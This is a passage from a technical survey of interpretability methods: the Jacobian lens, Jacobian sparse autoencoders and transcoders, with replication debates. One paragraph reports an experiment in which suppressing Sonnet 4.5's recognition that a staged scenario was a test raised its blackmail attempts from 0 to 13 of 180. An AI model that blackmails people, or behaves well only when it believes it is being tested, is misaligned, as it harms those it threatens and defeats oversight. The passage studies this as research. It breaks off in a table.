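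A further test used concept vectors computed without the J-lens. For each intermediate concept, the researchers averaged the activations over several prompts that implied it and subtracted the average over all the concepts. They then split each vector into a combination of 25 J-lens vectors, which typically accounted for 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder. On 90 prompts, swapping the J-lens part redirected the answer 61% of the time, and swapping the remainder did so 28% of the time. When they swapped the remainder but held the J-lens coordinates at their original values, the rate fell to 6%. So the J-lens directions, which survive averaging over inputs, produce most of the effect on these tasks, although they account for little of each vector's variance.

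The method is less reliable when the same swap has to work for many different questions. With 16 question templates, such as those asking for a country's capital or language, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. Most failures involved concepts whose J-lens vectors were only weakly present before the edit. Swaps worked best for country names and worst for number words.

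Some uses of a concept also bypass these directions. The researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while Sonnet 4.5 processed a question asking for a famous author in the language of a Spanish passage. The model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

### A computed map against a learned one

Two older methods have the same form as the J-lens but differ in how they map layer ℓ to the last layer. The logit lens applies the final normalisation and W_U directly to h_ℓ, which in effect assumes that every layer represents concepts along the same directions. The tuned lens is a small surrogate for the remaining layers. It replaces h_ℓ with Ah_ℓ + b, where the matrix A and the vector b are trained for each layer. Training usually starts with A as the identity matrix and minimises the KL divergence (a measure of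 how far one probability distribution is from another) between the lens's prediction and the model's final output. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) follows this procedure.

Gurnee and colleagues compared all three lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts. For each lens, they measured how often the concept appeared among the top k tokens at any layer, and combined the results for many values of k into one score.

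| Lens | Map to the last layer | Prediction of the next token | Recovery of intermediate concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | none | second through most layers | second |
| Tuned lens | trained matrix and constant | best | worst |
| J-lens | mean Jacobian | worst through most layers | best |

The tuned lens has the lowest approximation error on the quantity it was trained to match but is the least useful for following the computation. On one prompt, the J-lens list moves from "color" to "Mars" to "red" as depth increases, while the tuned lens gives the answer, "red", from 38% of the way through the model. In the earliest layers, the tuned lens's matrix A is almost the identity, and nearly all of its advantage over the logit lens comes from b, which is the same for every input. On the two-step prompts, removing the J-lens vector for the intermediate concept also changed the output distribution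 about twice as much, in KL divergence, as removing the corresponding tuned-lens or logit-lens vector.

A learned map can go wrong in this way because it may use any correlation that helps it predict. Suppose the final value is y = c, where c is a number at another position. The activation h is 1 or −1 equally often, and c equals h on three quarters of inputs and −h on the rest. The best linear prediction of y from h has slope 0.5 and reduces the mean squared error from 1 to 0.75. But editing h while c stays fixed has no effect on y, so the Jacobian of y with respect to h is 0 at every input.

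In one special case, the computed and learned maps coincide. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, treat the final vector as a smooth function f of the activation h. They apply Stein's lemma, a standard result about the normal distribution, to show that if h is normally distributed, then

E[J_f(h)] = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹

The right side is the slope of an ordinary least-squares regression, so averaging Jacobians and fitting a linear map would give the same matrix. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object that activations in transformers are far from normally distributed, with a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The result also requires the output to depend only on h, but in a transformer the output depends on other positions too. The example with c shows that the two maps can then differ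 even if every variable follows a simple distribution. Yan and colleagues give a formula for the error when h is not normal, and they found that this error shrinks towards the last layer of Qwen3-8B.

The three-way comparison does not isolate the effect of computing a map rather than learning one, however, because the tuned lens predicts only the next token, while the J-lens also includes effects on later positions. Neel Nanda points out in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* that J-lens variants restricted to a single position only mildly outperformed the logit lens in the quantitative tests. Much of the J-lens's advantage over the logit lens therefore comes from including later positions. Isolating the effect of differentiation would require training a linear map on the same later positions and comparing its directions in the same interventions. The existing results do show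 that a surrogate can predict a model's output better than a computed map and still be worse at showing the intermediate steps.

The J-lens's advantage over the logit lens also varies from case to case. *J-Space* (2026) applies both lenses to Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". "Spiders" appears at layer 21 with the J-lens and ranks first at layers 22 to 24, while "spider" appears only after layer 26 with the logit lens. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a study of Minerva-7B, the J-lens detected slightly more suppressed answers than the logit lens at every depth, for example 14 against 12 in the first third of the model. According to the paper, the counts alone do not show which lens is right.

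### Which directions survive the average

The two-input example suggests that a direction survives averaging if its effect is large and consistent. Ostrow and colleagues make this precise for the J-lens. For a direction v of length 1, they show that

‖J̄v‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v)

The first factor, a(v), is the average size of the response to a small change along v. The lag coherence ρ_τ is the fraction of that size left after averaging over later positions in a text. It is 1 if the effect stays the same from token to token and low if it keeps changing sign. The context coherence ρ_c is the fraction that then remains after averaging over contexts. In the example, which has no positions, x₁ and x₂ both have a response size of 1, but the context coherence is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂.

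J-lens vectors can matter a lot while accounting for little of the activation, because none of the three factors depends on how much the activations vary along v. Gurnee and colleagues found that sparse combinations of J-lens vectors never explained more than 10% of the variance. The mean can also miss a feature that is important in every context if the feature's effect reverses with context.

Averaging also changes the singular values, which researchers use to judge how many directions matter. The matrices diag(2, 0) and diag(0, 2) each have only one nonzero singular value, but their mean is the identity, whose two singular values are both 1. Ostrow and colleagues construct a larger family in which every matrix has the same rapidly decaying singular values, but the singular values of the mean all approach the same number.

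They then looked for such differences in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3 14B. For each model they computed 768 exact Jacobians from the middle layer to the last, one token ahead, on 96 texts that included encyclopedia articles in six languages, code, poems and contracts. They compared the 100 largest singular values of each Jacobian, and the corresponding directions, with those of the mean. In two-dimensional plots the mean stood apart from the individual Jacobians in all four models. The plots don't show how much this affects the J-lens's word lists, but the separation is a good reason not to infer from a mean Jacobian how many directions matter at a typical input. For example, the effective rank of about 7 that Fernando and Guitchounts found in Llama 3.1 8B describes individual Jacobians, and their mean could have a much higher rank. Averaging the singular values of the individual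 Jacobians describes the typical input better than computing the singular values of their mean.

Researchers have so far tested the three-factor theory only on small models. Ostrow and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on sequences generated by three hidden variables, varying one factor at a time. When the variables differed in how long they persisted, the leading directions of the mean Jacobian matched them in the predicted order in every training run. When they differed in how fast their effects rotated from token to token, the order was right in every run at the first layer and in all but one at the second. The results were noisier when the meaning of a variable flipped with context. The transformers treated even the least consistent variable much more consistently than predicted, so real models may lose less to this kind of cancellation than the theory suggests.

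Weighting the average can preserve effects that a plain average discards. Ostrow and colleagues multiply the effects on successive later tokens by an oscillating factor, which brings out effects that would otherwise cancel. Yan and colleagues found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the squared size of the Jacobians, and tried averaging only the largest Jacobians. On Qwen3-8B, they counted the combinations of layer and position where the intermediate concept was among the top ten tokens. Keeping the top 20% of pairs raised the average count from 18.7 to 22.1, with gains on five of six tasks and a slight loss on two-step questions. Keeping only the top 1% lowered it to 16.5.

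### Objections and replications

In a review commissioned by Anthropic, Nanda accepts the central finding that models store intermediate results along directions the J-lens can approximate. Nanda and two colleagues reproduced several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, averaging over only 25 texts. Gurnee and colleagues had already found that averaging over 10 texts was enough for the J-lens to outperform the other two lenses.

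Nanda's main reservation is that averaging over ordinary text is a crude way to find these directions, and will miss concepts and produce false positives. The errors matter more when intervening on a model than when reading from it. Removing an imperfect direction removes only part of the concept, and strengthening the edit to compensate also amplifies the error. Nanda therefore recommends the J-lens for generating hypotheses about a model's behavior and is more doubtful about using it to confirm them. The J-lens also has vectors only for single-token concepts. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this limit and propose an extension to longer phrases, which they expect others to improve.

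One disputed intervention uses a staged scenario in which a model could blackmail someone. Gurnee and colleagues removed the J-lens vectors for words such as "fake" and "fictional" from Sonnet 4.5. The share of responses that called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. They conclude that recognising the test had helped to restrain the model. Nanda suggests that part of the effect may arise because the edit mainly stops the model from writing those words, and what a model has written influences what it does next.

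Nanda also considered whether swapping "France" for another country might work only because the directions for France and Paris overlap. For the Claude models, Nanda finds the difference in depth between intermediate and answer swaps a convincing reply to this concern. On some prompts in the Qwen replication, however, the two swaps were about equally effective.

Nanda thinks a more basic limitation is that the J-lens identifies the variables a model stores but gives little information about how the model computes them. The mean Jacobian from layer ℓ to the end merges everything in between into one matrix, so a researcher who wants to know how a particular MLP block produced "spider" still needs a description of that block.

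The J-lens may also work poorly in small models. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the J-lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested. Using 150 texts instead of 30 made almost no difference, and the correct answer still had rank 405 at the ninth layer. Gurnee and colleagues would partly expect the J-lens to predict the answer poorly, but it also did worse on a task that the post's author thought should favor it.

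In the Claude models, the word lists are mostly unintelligible for roughly the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues could not tell whether those layers contain nothing the model could put into words or whether the mean Jacobian fails over so many layers. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* presents a modified lens that gives fewer incoherent tokens there and sometimes reveals concepts the J-lens never shows. Removing its directions for intermediate concepts also has larger effects, so at least part of the problem appears to lie in the J-lens.

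## Finding coordinates in which the exact Jacobian is sparse

An MLP block's exact Jacobian is dense in the coordinates of the residual stream, but it may be sparse between features, because different inputs use different features. The component f from the earlier example illustrates this. No single pair of axes leaves just one nonzero entry in its Jacobian at all three of the inputs (2, 1), (1, 2) and (1, −2). Three features can do so if each input uses only two of them. Let a = (1, 1), b = (0, −1) and c = (−1, 1):

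| Input | Written in features | Jacobian in x₁ and x₂ | Jacobian in the active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2a + b | [2, 0] | a: 2, b: 0 |
| (1, 2) | 1.5a + 0.5c | [1, 1] | a: 2, c: 0 |
| (1, −2) | a + 3b | [1, −1] | a: 0, b: 1 |

The derivative with respect to a feature is the ordinary Jacobian times the feature's direction. Every number in the last column is therefore an exact derivative of f, computed without a surrogate.

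These features suit f because they were picked by hand. Jacobian SAEs (JSAEs), which Farnik and colleagues presented at ICML in 2025, learn such features instead. The method trains one SAE on an MLP block's input and another on its output, with a penalty on the Jacobian between their features. It doesn't change the block itself, so the derivatives are still those of the original block. The approximation error comes from the SAEs, which don't reconstruct the block's input and output perfectly.

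### Training the two SAEs

The penalty applies to the function that takes the input SAE's features to the output SAE's features:

f_s = e_y ∘ f ∘ d_x ∘ τ_k

From right to left, τ_k is the TopK function, d_x decodes the features into an input for the block, f is the block itself, and e_y encodes the block's output. If J is the Jacobian of f_s, the training loss is

L = MSE(x, x̂) + MSE(y, ŷ) + (λ/k²) Σ |Jᵢⱼ|

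The first two terms are the mean squared errors of the two reconstructions. The third is an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the Jacobian's entries. It shrinks small entries as strongly as large ones, so it tends to leave a few large entries and many near zero. A penalty on squares would mostly shrink the large entries. At most k² entries can be nonzero at any token, so dividing by k² gives their average size. λ sets the weight of sparsity relative to reconstruction, and λ = 0 gives two ordinary SAEs. The loss needs no separate term for the number of active features, because TopK fixes it.

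In the forum post *[PAPER] Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik reports trying about a dozen penalties. One called SCAD, which stops growing once an entry is large, gave a slightly better trade-off than L1, but the paper uses L1 because it is simpler.

Both SAEs are trained on the original model's activations because training the output SAE on f(x̂) was unstable. Training was least stable at the start, when the input SAE did not yet provide meaningful data for training the output SAE and the Jacobian penalty carried the instability back to the input SAE.

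Training a pair of SAEs on Pythia-70m took 72 minutes. Two ordinary SAEs would presumably take about 66, so the penalty itself adds only about a tenth to the training time. Most of the slowdown relative to a single SAE comes from training a second one, although *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026), which proposes a related penalty, cites this result as showing that such a penalty makes training about twice as slow.

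### Sparsity gained and accuracy lost

Farnik and colleagues trained JSAEs on Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, using 300 million tokens of text and k = 32. The method does not make the Jacobian entries between active features exactly zero, so they counted how many exceeded small thresholds such as 0.01. On average over 10 million tokens, JSAEs had far fewer entries above these thresholds than ordinary SAEs.

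A larger λ gives a sparser Jacobian but worse reconstructions. On layer 15 of Pythia-410m, the best compromise was around λ = 0.5. At that value, replacing the activations with their reconstructions hurt the model's next-token predictions only slightly more than with ordinary SAEs. On layer 3 of Pythia-70m, the best value was around 1, and on layer 7 of Pythia-160m, every measure of quality got worse above 1. With the same settings for every layer, reconstruction was generally poorer in the middle layers, and Farnik and colleagues suspect that each layer needs its own tuning.

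Almost all of the damage occurs in the output SAE, and the paper doesn't explain why. One likely reason is that the output SAE can reduce the penalty by shrinking its encoder weights, which appear in the formula for the Jacobian. This makes its features' activations too small to reconstruct the block's output properly. The input SAE appears in the formula through its decoder, and training rescales every decoder direction to length 1 after each step, so it can reduce the penalty only by changing those directions or which features are active. If this is the cause, SCAD should do less damage than L1, because shrinking entries that are already large doesn't reduce the SCAD penalty.

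JSAE features seem about as interpretable as those of ordinary SAEs. Farnik and colleagues scored them by fuzzing, in which one language model writes an explanation of a feature from examples and another uses the explanation to judge whether highlighted tokens activate the feature. JSAEs and ordinary SAEs scored about the same on every layer of Pythia-70m and every odd-numbered layer of Pythia-410m. This is a weak test, because ordinary SAEs scored roughly as well on transformers with random weights as on trained ones in earlier work that Farnik and colleagues cite.

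The scores also apply to individual features, but JSAEs are meant to explain connections between features. Farnik and colleagues looked at the pairs of features with the largest average Jacobian entries in Pythia-410m. In one pair, both features are active on the first part of a negative contraction, such as "didn" before "'t". In another, both respond to "non-", and in a third, to text about food service. These pairs are easy to label but show little computation, because the output feature responds to much the same text as the input feature. In a more informative pair, the input feature responds weakly to "there" and strongly to a following "may" or "would", while the output feature responds to both. Farnik and colleagues consider interpreting pairs a subtle problem and leave it for later work. One commenter on the post wanted a clear improvement on some interpretability measure or a compelling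 example, and Farnik agreed that this would strengthen the paper.

Their summary statistics also bear on whether one can average these Jacobians. Within a typical pair, the entry's standard deviation across tokens was about a quarter of its average size in the two smaller models, and almost 40% in Pythia-410m. Averaging would mostly preserve entries this stable, whereas the slopes of f with respect to x₂ cancel. But the typical pair was active together only two to six times in the sample, too few to estimate the entry's variation well.

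### A test that cuts connections

*SCALAR* (Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model could do without the small Jacobian entries, which counting the large ones doesn't show. It ranks the connections between two SAEs by importance, keeps only the top n, and measures the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and those of the reduced model. The score is the area under the curve of KL divergence against n, so a lower score means that fewer connections are enough.

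They compared JSAEs with ordinary TopK SAEs on a four-layer transformer with 216,000 parameters that they had trained on Shakespeare. For each layer, they tried 12 values of λ from 0.001 to 0.01 and reported the best. Their λ multiplies the plain sum of the entries, so it is not comparable with the values above. The JSAEs' total score across all four layers was 8.5% better, but they did better in only two of the layers.

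The score also counts reconstruction error, because its reference is the original model. Fillingham and colleagues also computed a second version, whose reference is the model with both SAEs inserted and every connection intact. This version mostly isolates the effect of removing connections. The table gives JSAE scores divided by ordinary SAE scores, so a number below 1 favors JSAEs.

| MLP block | Original reference, best λ | Original reference, λ = 0.01 | Second reference, λ = 0.01 |
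|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.0 | 18 | 0.32 |
| Second | 0.75 | 4.8 | 0.34 |
| Third | 0.90 | 2.6 | 0.09 |
| Fourth | 1.14 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

In the first three blocks, a strong penalty concentrated the computation in fewer connections, but the harm to reconstruction outweighed this benefit. The ratio of 7 in the first block overstates the difference, because both scores there are tiny. In the fourth block, the penalty made even the second score worse at every λ, so a smaller L1 sum did not mean that fewer connections mattered. The model is very small, and Fillingham and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed the best λ in some layers. Still, this is a more direct test than counting entries, and JSAEs show a much smaller advantage on it.

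Fillingham and colleagues also propose Staircase SAEs, which have no Jacobian penalty. The SAE at each layer reuses the features of all earlier layers and adds some of its own, so a concept that passes through a layer unchanged can keep the same feature. Across an MLP block together with its normalisation and the residual stream around it, Staircase SAEs improved the summed score by 19% over ordinary SAEs, or by 60% after dividing by the number of possible connections. Across whole transformer layers, the summed score was 29% worse and the divided score was 63% better. Fillingham and colleagues note that adding inactive features can inflate the divided score.

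### Local slopes and larger changes

A Jacobian entry near zero rules out a strong effect only for small changes. To test larger changes, Farnik and colleagues took pairs of input and output features that were both active at some token. They varied the input feature from 0 to at least 5, kept the other input features fixed, and recorded the output feature as a function of the input feature. Of 10,000 these functions, 88% were straight lines, 10% were flat and then jumped to a sloping line, and 2% were neither, though most of these curved only gently. Straight lines were more common with JSAEs than with ordinary SAEs, so the penalty seems to select features that the block relates more linearly.

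In the test described earlier, on 10 million pairs from layer 15 of Pythia-410m, the Jacobian also predicted the effect of subtracting 1 from an input feature for 97.7% of pairs. This is strong evidence that most near-zero entries mean a negligible effect, but weaker evidence about the large entries. The penalty makes most entries small, so predicting almost no change will be right for most pairs, and the overall rate could be high even if predictions fail more often for the few strong connections.

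Most of the misses are the threshold crossings mentioned earlier, which TopK causes. Suppose an output feature has a score of 0.91 before TopK and is the weakest of the 32 active features, while the strongest inactive feature has a score of 0.90. The Jacobian entry that connects the first feature to some input feature is 0.02. Subtracting 1 from the input feature lowers the score from 0.91 to 0.89, as the Jacobian predicts. But the feature now ranks 33rd, so its activation falls from 0.91 to 0, and the other feature's activation jumps from 0 to 0.90. The Jacobian predicts neither jump. The 97.7% covers only output features that were active before the change, so it doesn't count jumps by features that were inactive.

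The miss rate is only 2.3% per pair, but each input feature is paired with 32 active output features, so changing one input feature produces about 0.7 misses on average. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) measured the problem directly on five public pairs of TopK SAEs for small Pythia models. Setting one feature to zero changed which features were active at the next layer in 74–89% of cases. In those cases, the features that switched on or off accounted for 73–84% of the total squared change, on average. These were ordinary SAEs on the residual stream with a whole transformer layer between them, so JSAEs around one MLP block may do better.

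Li uses the derivatives to predict the new score of every output feature, including inactive ones, and then applies TopK again. On one Pythia-70m pair, this remedy reduced the median error from 0.739 to 0.121, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1. The derivatives were therefore accurate enough, and most of the error came from assuming that the same features stay active. With ReLU SAEs, whose features fall continuously to zero, the error was only 0.075 even without the remedy. A JSAE user can apply the remedy by keeping all rows of the output encoder instead of only the active ones. If one needs only the results of a few dozen interventions, rerunning the layer is exact and, in Li's timings, faster.

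### Random weights and the rescaling objection

The example with a, b and c suggests that a method that chooses features to suit the Jacobian might make almost any function look sparse. To test this, Farnik and colleagues reset the weights of Pythia models to random values and trained both kinds of SAE on them. With either kind, the trained models had fewer large Jacobian entries than the random ones, and the penalty reduced the number by a larger proportion in the trained models. Farnik and colleagues conclude that models learn sparse computation during training, and that JSAEs detect it.

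The rescaling objection described earlier, from the commenter jacob_drori, was about this comparison. The trained model might look sparser only because its Jacobian entries are smaller overall.

Norms that weight large entries differently can separate shrinking from sparsity. The Lₚ norm of a list of numbers is the pth root of the sum of their absolute values raised to the power p, and as p grows it approaches the largest absolute value. For a Jacobian with four entries:

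| Entries | Number above 0.6 | L1 norm | L4 norm | Largest entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 4 | 1.41 | 1 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Comparing different norms of the Jacobian shows whether it has become sparser or only smaller. Halving every entry halves every norm, while sparsity lowers the L1 norm a lot but leaves the largest entry unchanged. Farnik and colleagues computed these norms for one layer of Pythia-70m and found that the penalty made the Jacobian slightly smaller but mostly made it sparser.

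This answers the objection for the comparison between JSAEs and ordinary SAEs on the same model, but not for the comparison between trained and random weights, which is the one jacob_drori was criticizing. Farnik agreed that the second comparison needs more data and said it was not a central claim of the paper, although the published abstract lists it among the main findings. Farnik had considered dividing each Jacobian by its L2 norm before counting, but thought this norm depends too much on the many small entries. The L4 norm or the largest entry seemed more promising to Farnik.

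Measures that ignore overall scale would still not answer jacob_drori's second point, because they depend on the relative scales of the features, which may differ between a trained model and a random one. For example, if one stretches all the model's activations along the direction of one output feature and retrains the SAEs, every Jacobian entry for that feature grows relative to the rest, although the computation is the same. One could at least divide each feature's activation by its typical size before computing the entries. Until someone repeats the control with such corrections, it remains suggestive evidence that trained blocks are easier to describe sparsely.

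### The model's computation or a description of it

Another commenter objected that the method makes the autoencoders' computation sparse, not the language model's, and asked why one shouldn't prune the model's weights instead. The objection is right in the sense that JSAE training changes only the coordinates and leaves the MLP block unchanged, still using all its weights. Pruning would produce a different network, and its remaining connections would still run between neurons, many of them polysemantic. A JSAE is meant to show which concepts in the block's input affect which concepts in its output.

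The sparse description may omit effects that fall within the SAEs' reconstruction errors. An effect counts towards the penalty only if it starts in an active input feature and ends in an active output feature. Training could therefore lower the penalty by moving effects out of the features and into the part of the output that the output SAE fails to reconstruct. This is worth checking because the output SAE is also where reconstruction suffers. For an input feature with decoder direction v, one can compute the true first-order change in the block's output, Jv, and compare it with the change that the output SAE's decoder builds from the predicted feature changes. If the two differ a lot, the sparse set of connections is missing much of what the feature does.

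Li's experiments show that reconstruction errors can matter a great deal with ordinary TopK SAEs. When one feature switched on and another switched off, the change they implied in the activation was typically 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the total actual change. An opposite change in the reconstruction error cancelled the excess. Many of the jumps therefore come from the TopK encoding, while the model's state changes smoothly.

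Li also found that more accurate predictions of the features can give less accurate predictions of the model's behavior. Li inserted the predicted features into Pythia-70m, left the old reconstruction error in place, and measured the error in the model's preference between two verb forms, only one of which agreed with the subject. The average error was 0.146 when Li kept the original set of active features and 0.237 when Li predicted no change. Applying TopK again gave an error of 0.285, although it had made the feature predictions much more accurate. A table of connections can therefore be accurate about the features but misleading about the model if one ignores what the SAEs leave out.

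The description also depends on the training run. Li trained TopK SAEs from six random starting points and wrote each run's features as sparse combinations of another run's. This recovered 85% of the squared size of the first run's connections between active features when all of the second run's features were available, but only 47% when the combinations were limited to its active features. Most of the loss involved features that fell just short of being active. So different runs contain much of the same information about the model, but the short tables that a person would read can look quite different. Li did not test JSAEs. Repeating the comparison with them would show whether the penalty makes the tables more or less consistent across runs.

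Farnik and colleagues similarly concede that a sparse Jacobian is necessary but not sufficient for each output to depend on only a few inputs. They use the linearity results to argue that it is usually sufficient here.

### Limits of the method so far

The models in these experiments have at most 410 million parameters and, unlike most recent models, ungated MLP blocks. As shown earlier, computing the active block of the Jacobian for a gated block takes only one extra matrix product, but it is less certain that good features exist for gated blocks. Jacob Dunefsky, one of the developers of transcoders, asked about this in a comment on the post because there is evidence that transcoders work less well on gated blocks. The structure of these blocks also gives some reason for concern, since a gated neuron responds along a direction that changes with the input. An input feature that has no effect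 through that neuron at one token may therefore have a strong effect at another. Fillingham and colleagues also used ungated blocks, so their study doesn't test whether good features exist for gated ones.

JSAEs also cover one MLP block at a time. To include normalisation and the residual stream around the block, Fillingham and colleagues replaced their model's normalisation layers with a function that acts on each coordinate separately, because they considered the Jacobian of ordinary normalisation too large to compute during training. This replacement is probably unnecessary, since one never needs to write that Jacobian out. With the RMSNorm formula given earlier, applying the Jacobian to 32 decoder directions takes about one dot product per direction. Attention is harder because its derivatives connect each position to all the earlier ones, and JSAEs have no efficient formula for it.

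Li's results suggest that training a pair of SAEs for each layer and multiplying the feature-to-feature Jacobians is a poor way to follow a computation through several layers, at least with ordinary SAEs. Predicting the features two layers ahead by way of the features in between gave a median error of 0.884, nearly as bad as predicting no change, because the calculation omits the reconstruction error in the middle. Differentiating through both layers in the residual stream, and converting to features only at the end, gave a median error of 0.053. The sparse Jacobians therefore compose poorly unless the calculation also includes what the SAEs leave out.

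## Training a transcoder as the surrogate

Jacobian SAEs leave the MLP block in place and change the coordinates around it, whereas a transcoder takes the block's place. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, took up an idea that others had proposed but not explored, and worked out how to trace computations with it. Their transcoder reads the block's input x and computes

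z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

This is the formula of a standard ReLU block, only wider and with few entries of z active at any token. Each feature i has an encoder vector eᵢ, its row of W_enc, which determines how active the feature is. It also has a decoder vector dᵢ, its column of W_dec, which it adds to the output in proportion to its activation. The training loss is

L = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

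The first term is the approximation error, and the second is an L1 penalty that pushes activations towards zero. However, halving every activation and doubling every decoder vector halves the penalty without changing the output. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026), a study of image generators, prevents this by rescaling every decoder vector to length 1 after each training step.

Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters, and found them at least as accurate as SAEs at the same sparsity. They also examined 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE on the same layer of Pythia-410M, without knowing which were which. They saw a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features, so predicting a block's output instead of reconstructing a vector doesn't seem to make features harder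 to interpret.

### A Jacobian with few terms

Since ReLU slopes are 0 or 1, the chain rule gives

J_TC = Σ dᵢeᵢᵀ

where the sum runs over the active features only. Each term is an outer product, a matrix that responds to one input direction and writes to one output direction, so it has rank 1. The rank of the sum is at most the number of active features.

The exact Jacobian of a ReLU block has the same form, with one term per active neuron. The transcoder's Jacobian has far fewer terms, and each belongs to a feature that a person can often label. It is still a dense matrix in residual stream coordinates, because the vectors dᵢ and eᵢ usually have no zero entries.

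The rank limit also restricts how closely a transcoder can match the true Jacobian. The best possible alignment between a matrix and any matrix of rank k is

√(sum of the k largest squared singular values / sum of all squared singular values)

If the true Jacobian had 1,000 equal singular values, a transcoder with 32 active features could reach an alignment of at most √(32/1000), or about 0.18. Real singular values are unequal, so the ceiling is higher. Computing it for the block in question helps separate misalignment due to sparsity from misalignment that better training could remove. The limit applies to each input separately. A transcoder's Jacobian averaged over many inputs can have full rank, because different inputs activate different features.

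### Fixed connections between features

What Dunefsky and colleagues wanted most from transcoders was a description of a connection that holds for every input. Suppose feature i belongs to the transcoder at one layer and feature j to the transcoder at a later layer. Feature i adds zᵢdᵢ to the residual stream, and feature j takes the dot product of the stream with eⱼ. The direct contribution of i to j is therefore

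zᵢ (dᵢ · eⱼ)

The second factor is a fixed number computed from the weights alone. The input determines only how active feature i is and whether feature j is above zero. The derivative between SAE features on either side of an MLP block, by contrast, contains the slopes σ′(z) of all the block's neurons, so it changes from token to token.

Dunefsky and colleagues describe an experiment on a single input that shows a feature for Polish surnames activating a later feature. The experiment can't show whether a feature for English surnames would do the same on another input. With transcoders, one can list the weights from every earlier feature to the later one. One can also multiply a feature's encoder vector by the initial vector of each token in the vocabulary to see which tokens would directly activate it. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky",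 "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so one can identify it as a surname feature without looking at any text.

The formula omits some input dependence. A normalisation layer before feature j divides the contribution by a number that varies from token to token. An attention head that carries the contribution to another position multiplies it by fixed matrices and by an attention weight that depends on the input.

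### Adding a linear term

A skip transcoder adds a single matrix that applies to every input:

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec + W_skip x

A skip transcoder adds a linear map W_skip from input to output, so its Jacobian is W_skip + Σ dᵢeᵢᵀ, which can have full rank however few features are active. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) proposes this skip connection as a remedy for the rank limit. On Pythia-160M with 32 active features, inserting a plain transcoder raised next-token loss by 1.23%, and a skip transcoder raised it by 0.73%. With 64 active features, the increases were 1.46% and 0.59%. The plain transcoder should have improved with more active features, so these figures probably contain noise, but the skip transcoder was better both times. Its features were no harder to interpret than the plain transcoder's.

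*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason for the linear term. If an MLP block partly just rotates or rescales its input, W_skip can compute that part and leave the features to represent the nonlinear part. The release includes transcoders with and without the term for every layer of the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, so practitioners can compare the two without training their own.

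If the layer between features i and j has a skip transcoder, the weight of the connection between them becomes eⱼ · (I + W_skip)dᵢ, which still doesn't depend on the input. But W_skip has no features to label, and for a stream of 1,000 dimensions it has a million entries, so whatever the block does through it stays as opaque as before.

### Features that write to many layers

Models often repeat themselves from layer to layer. A concept that one block writes to the stream may be amplified by the next several blocks, and a separate transcoder for each layer then needs a separate feature for each step. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), whose features read the stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

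a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = Σ W_dec^(k→ℓ) a^k, summed over all layers k ≤ ℓ

JumpReLU sets a value to zero if it is below a learned threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Training minimises the squared error summed over all layers, plus a penalty for each feature proportional to tanh(c‖dᵢ‖aᵢ), where dᵢ now concatenates all the feature's decoder vectors and c is a constant. Since tanh levels off at 1, a strongly active feature is penalised only slightly more than a moderately active one, so the penalty is closer to a count of active features than an L1 penalty is.

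On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer gave a path through seven successive Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reduced these to features in the first layer. On a prompt of this kind, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with separate transcoders. The shorter path is easier to read, but the original model may go through the steps that the CLT skips.

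The true output of the MLP block at layer ℓ depends only on x^ℓ, but a CLT's prediction of that output also depends on the stream at every earlier layer. The prediction's derivative with respect to x^ℓ itself can be very small. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a CLT on Qwen3-8B-Base with a budget of 360 active features per token shared across the model's 36 layers. After training, most of the middle layers had 12 to 14 active features each, and the last layer had only 0.90 on average. The last layer must therefore have no active features on at least a tenth of tokens. On those tokens, features from earlier layers still supply a prediction of the last layer's output, but its derivative with respect to that layer's input is exactly zero.

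The shared budget left 27.07% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained, compared with 27.64% when every layer had to use ten features. With ten features per layer, the error was highest in the middle of the model, exceeding 40% in layers 15 to 19. A CLT with JumpReLU, which Ameisen and colleagues had used, did worse on this model. It left 32.17% unexplained with 452 active features, and 41.2% of its features were almost never active.

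| Model | Features in the CLT | Active per token, all layers | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
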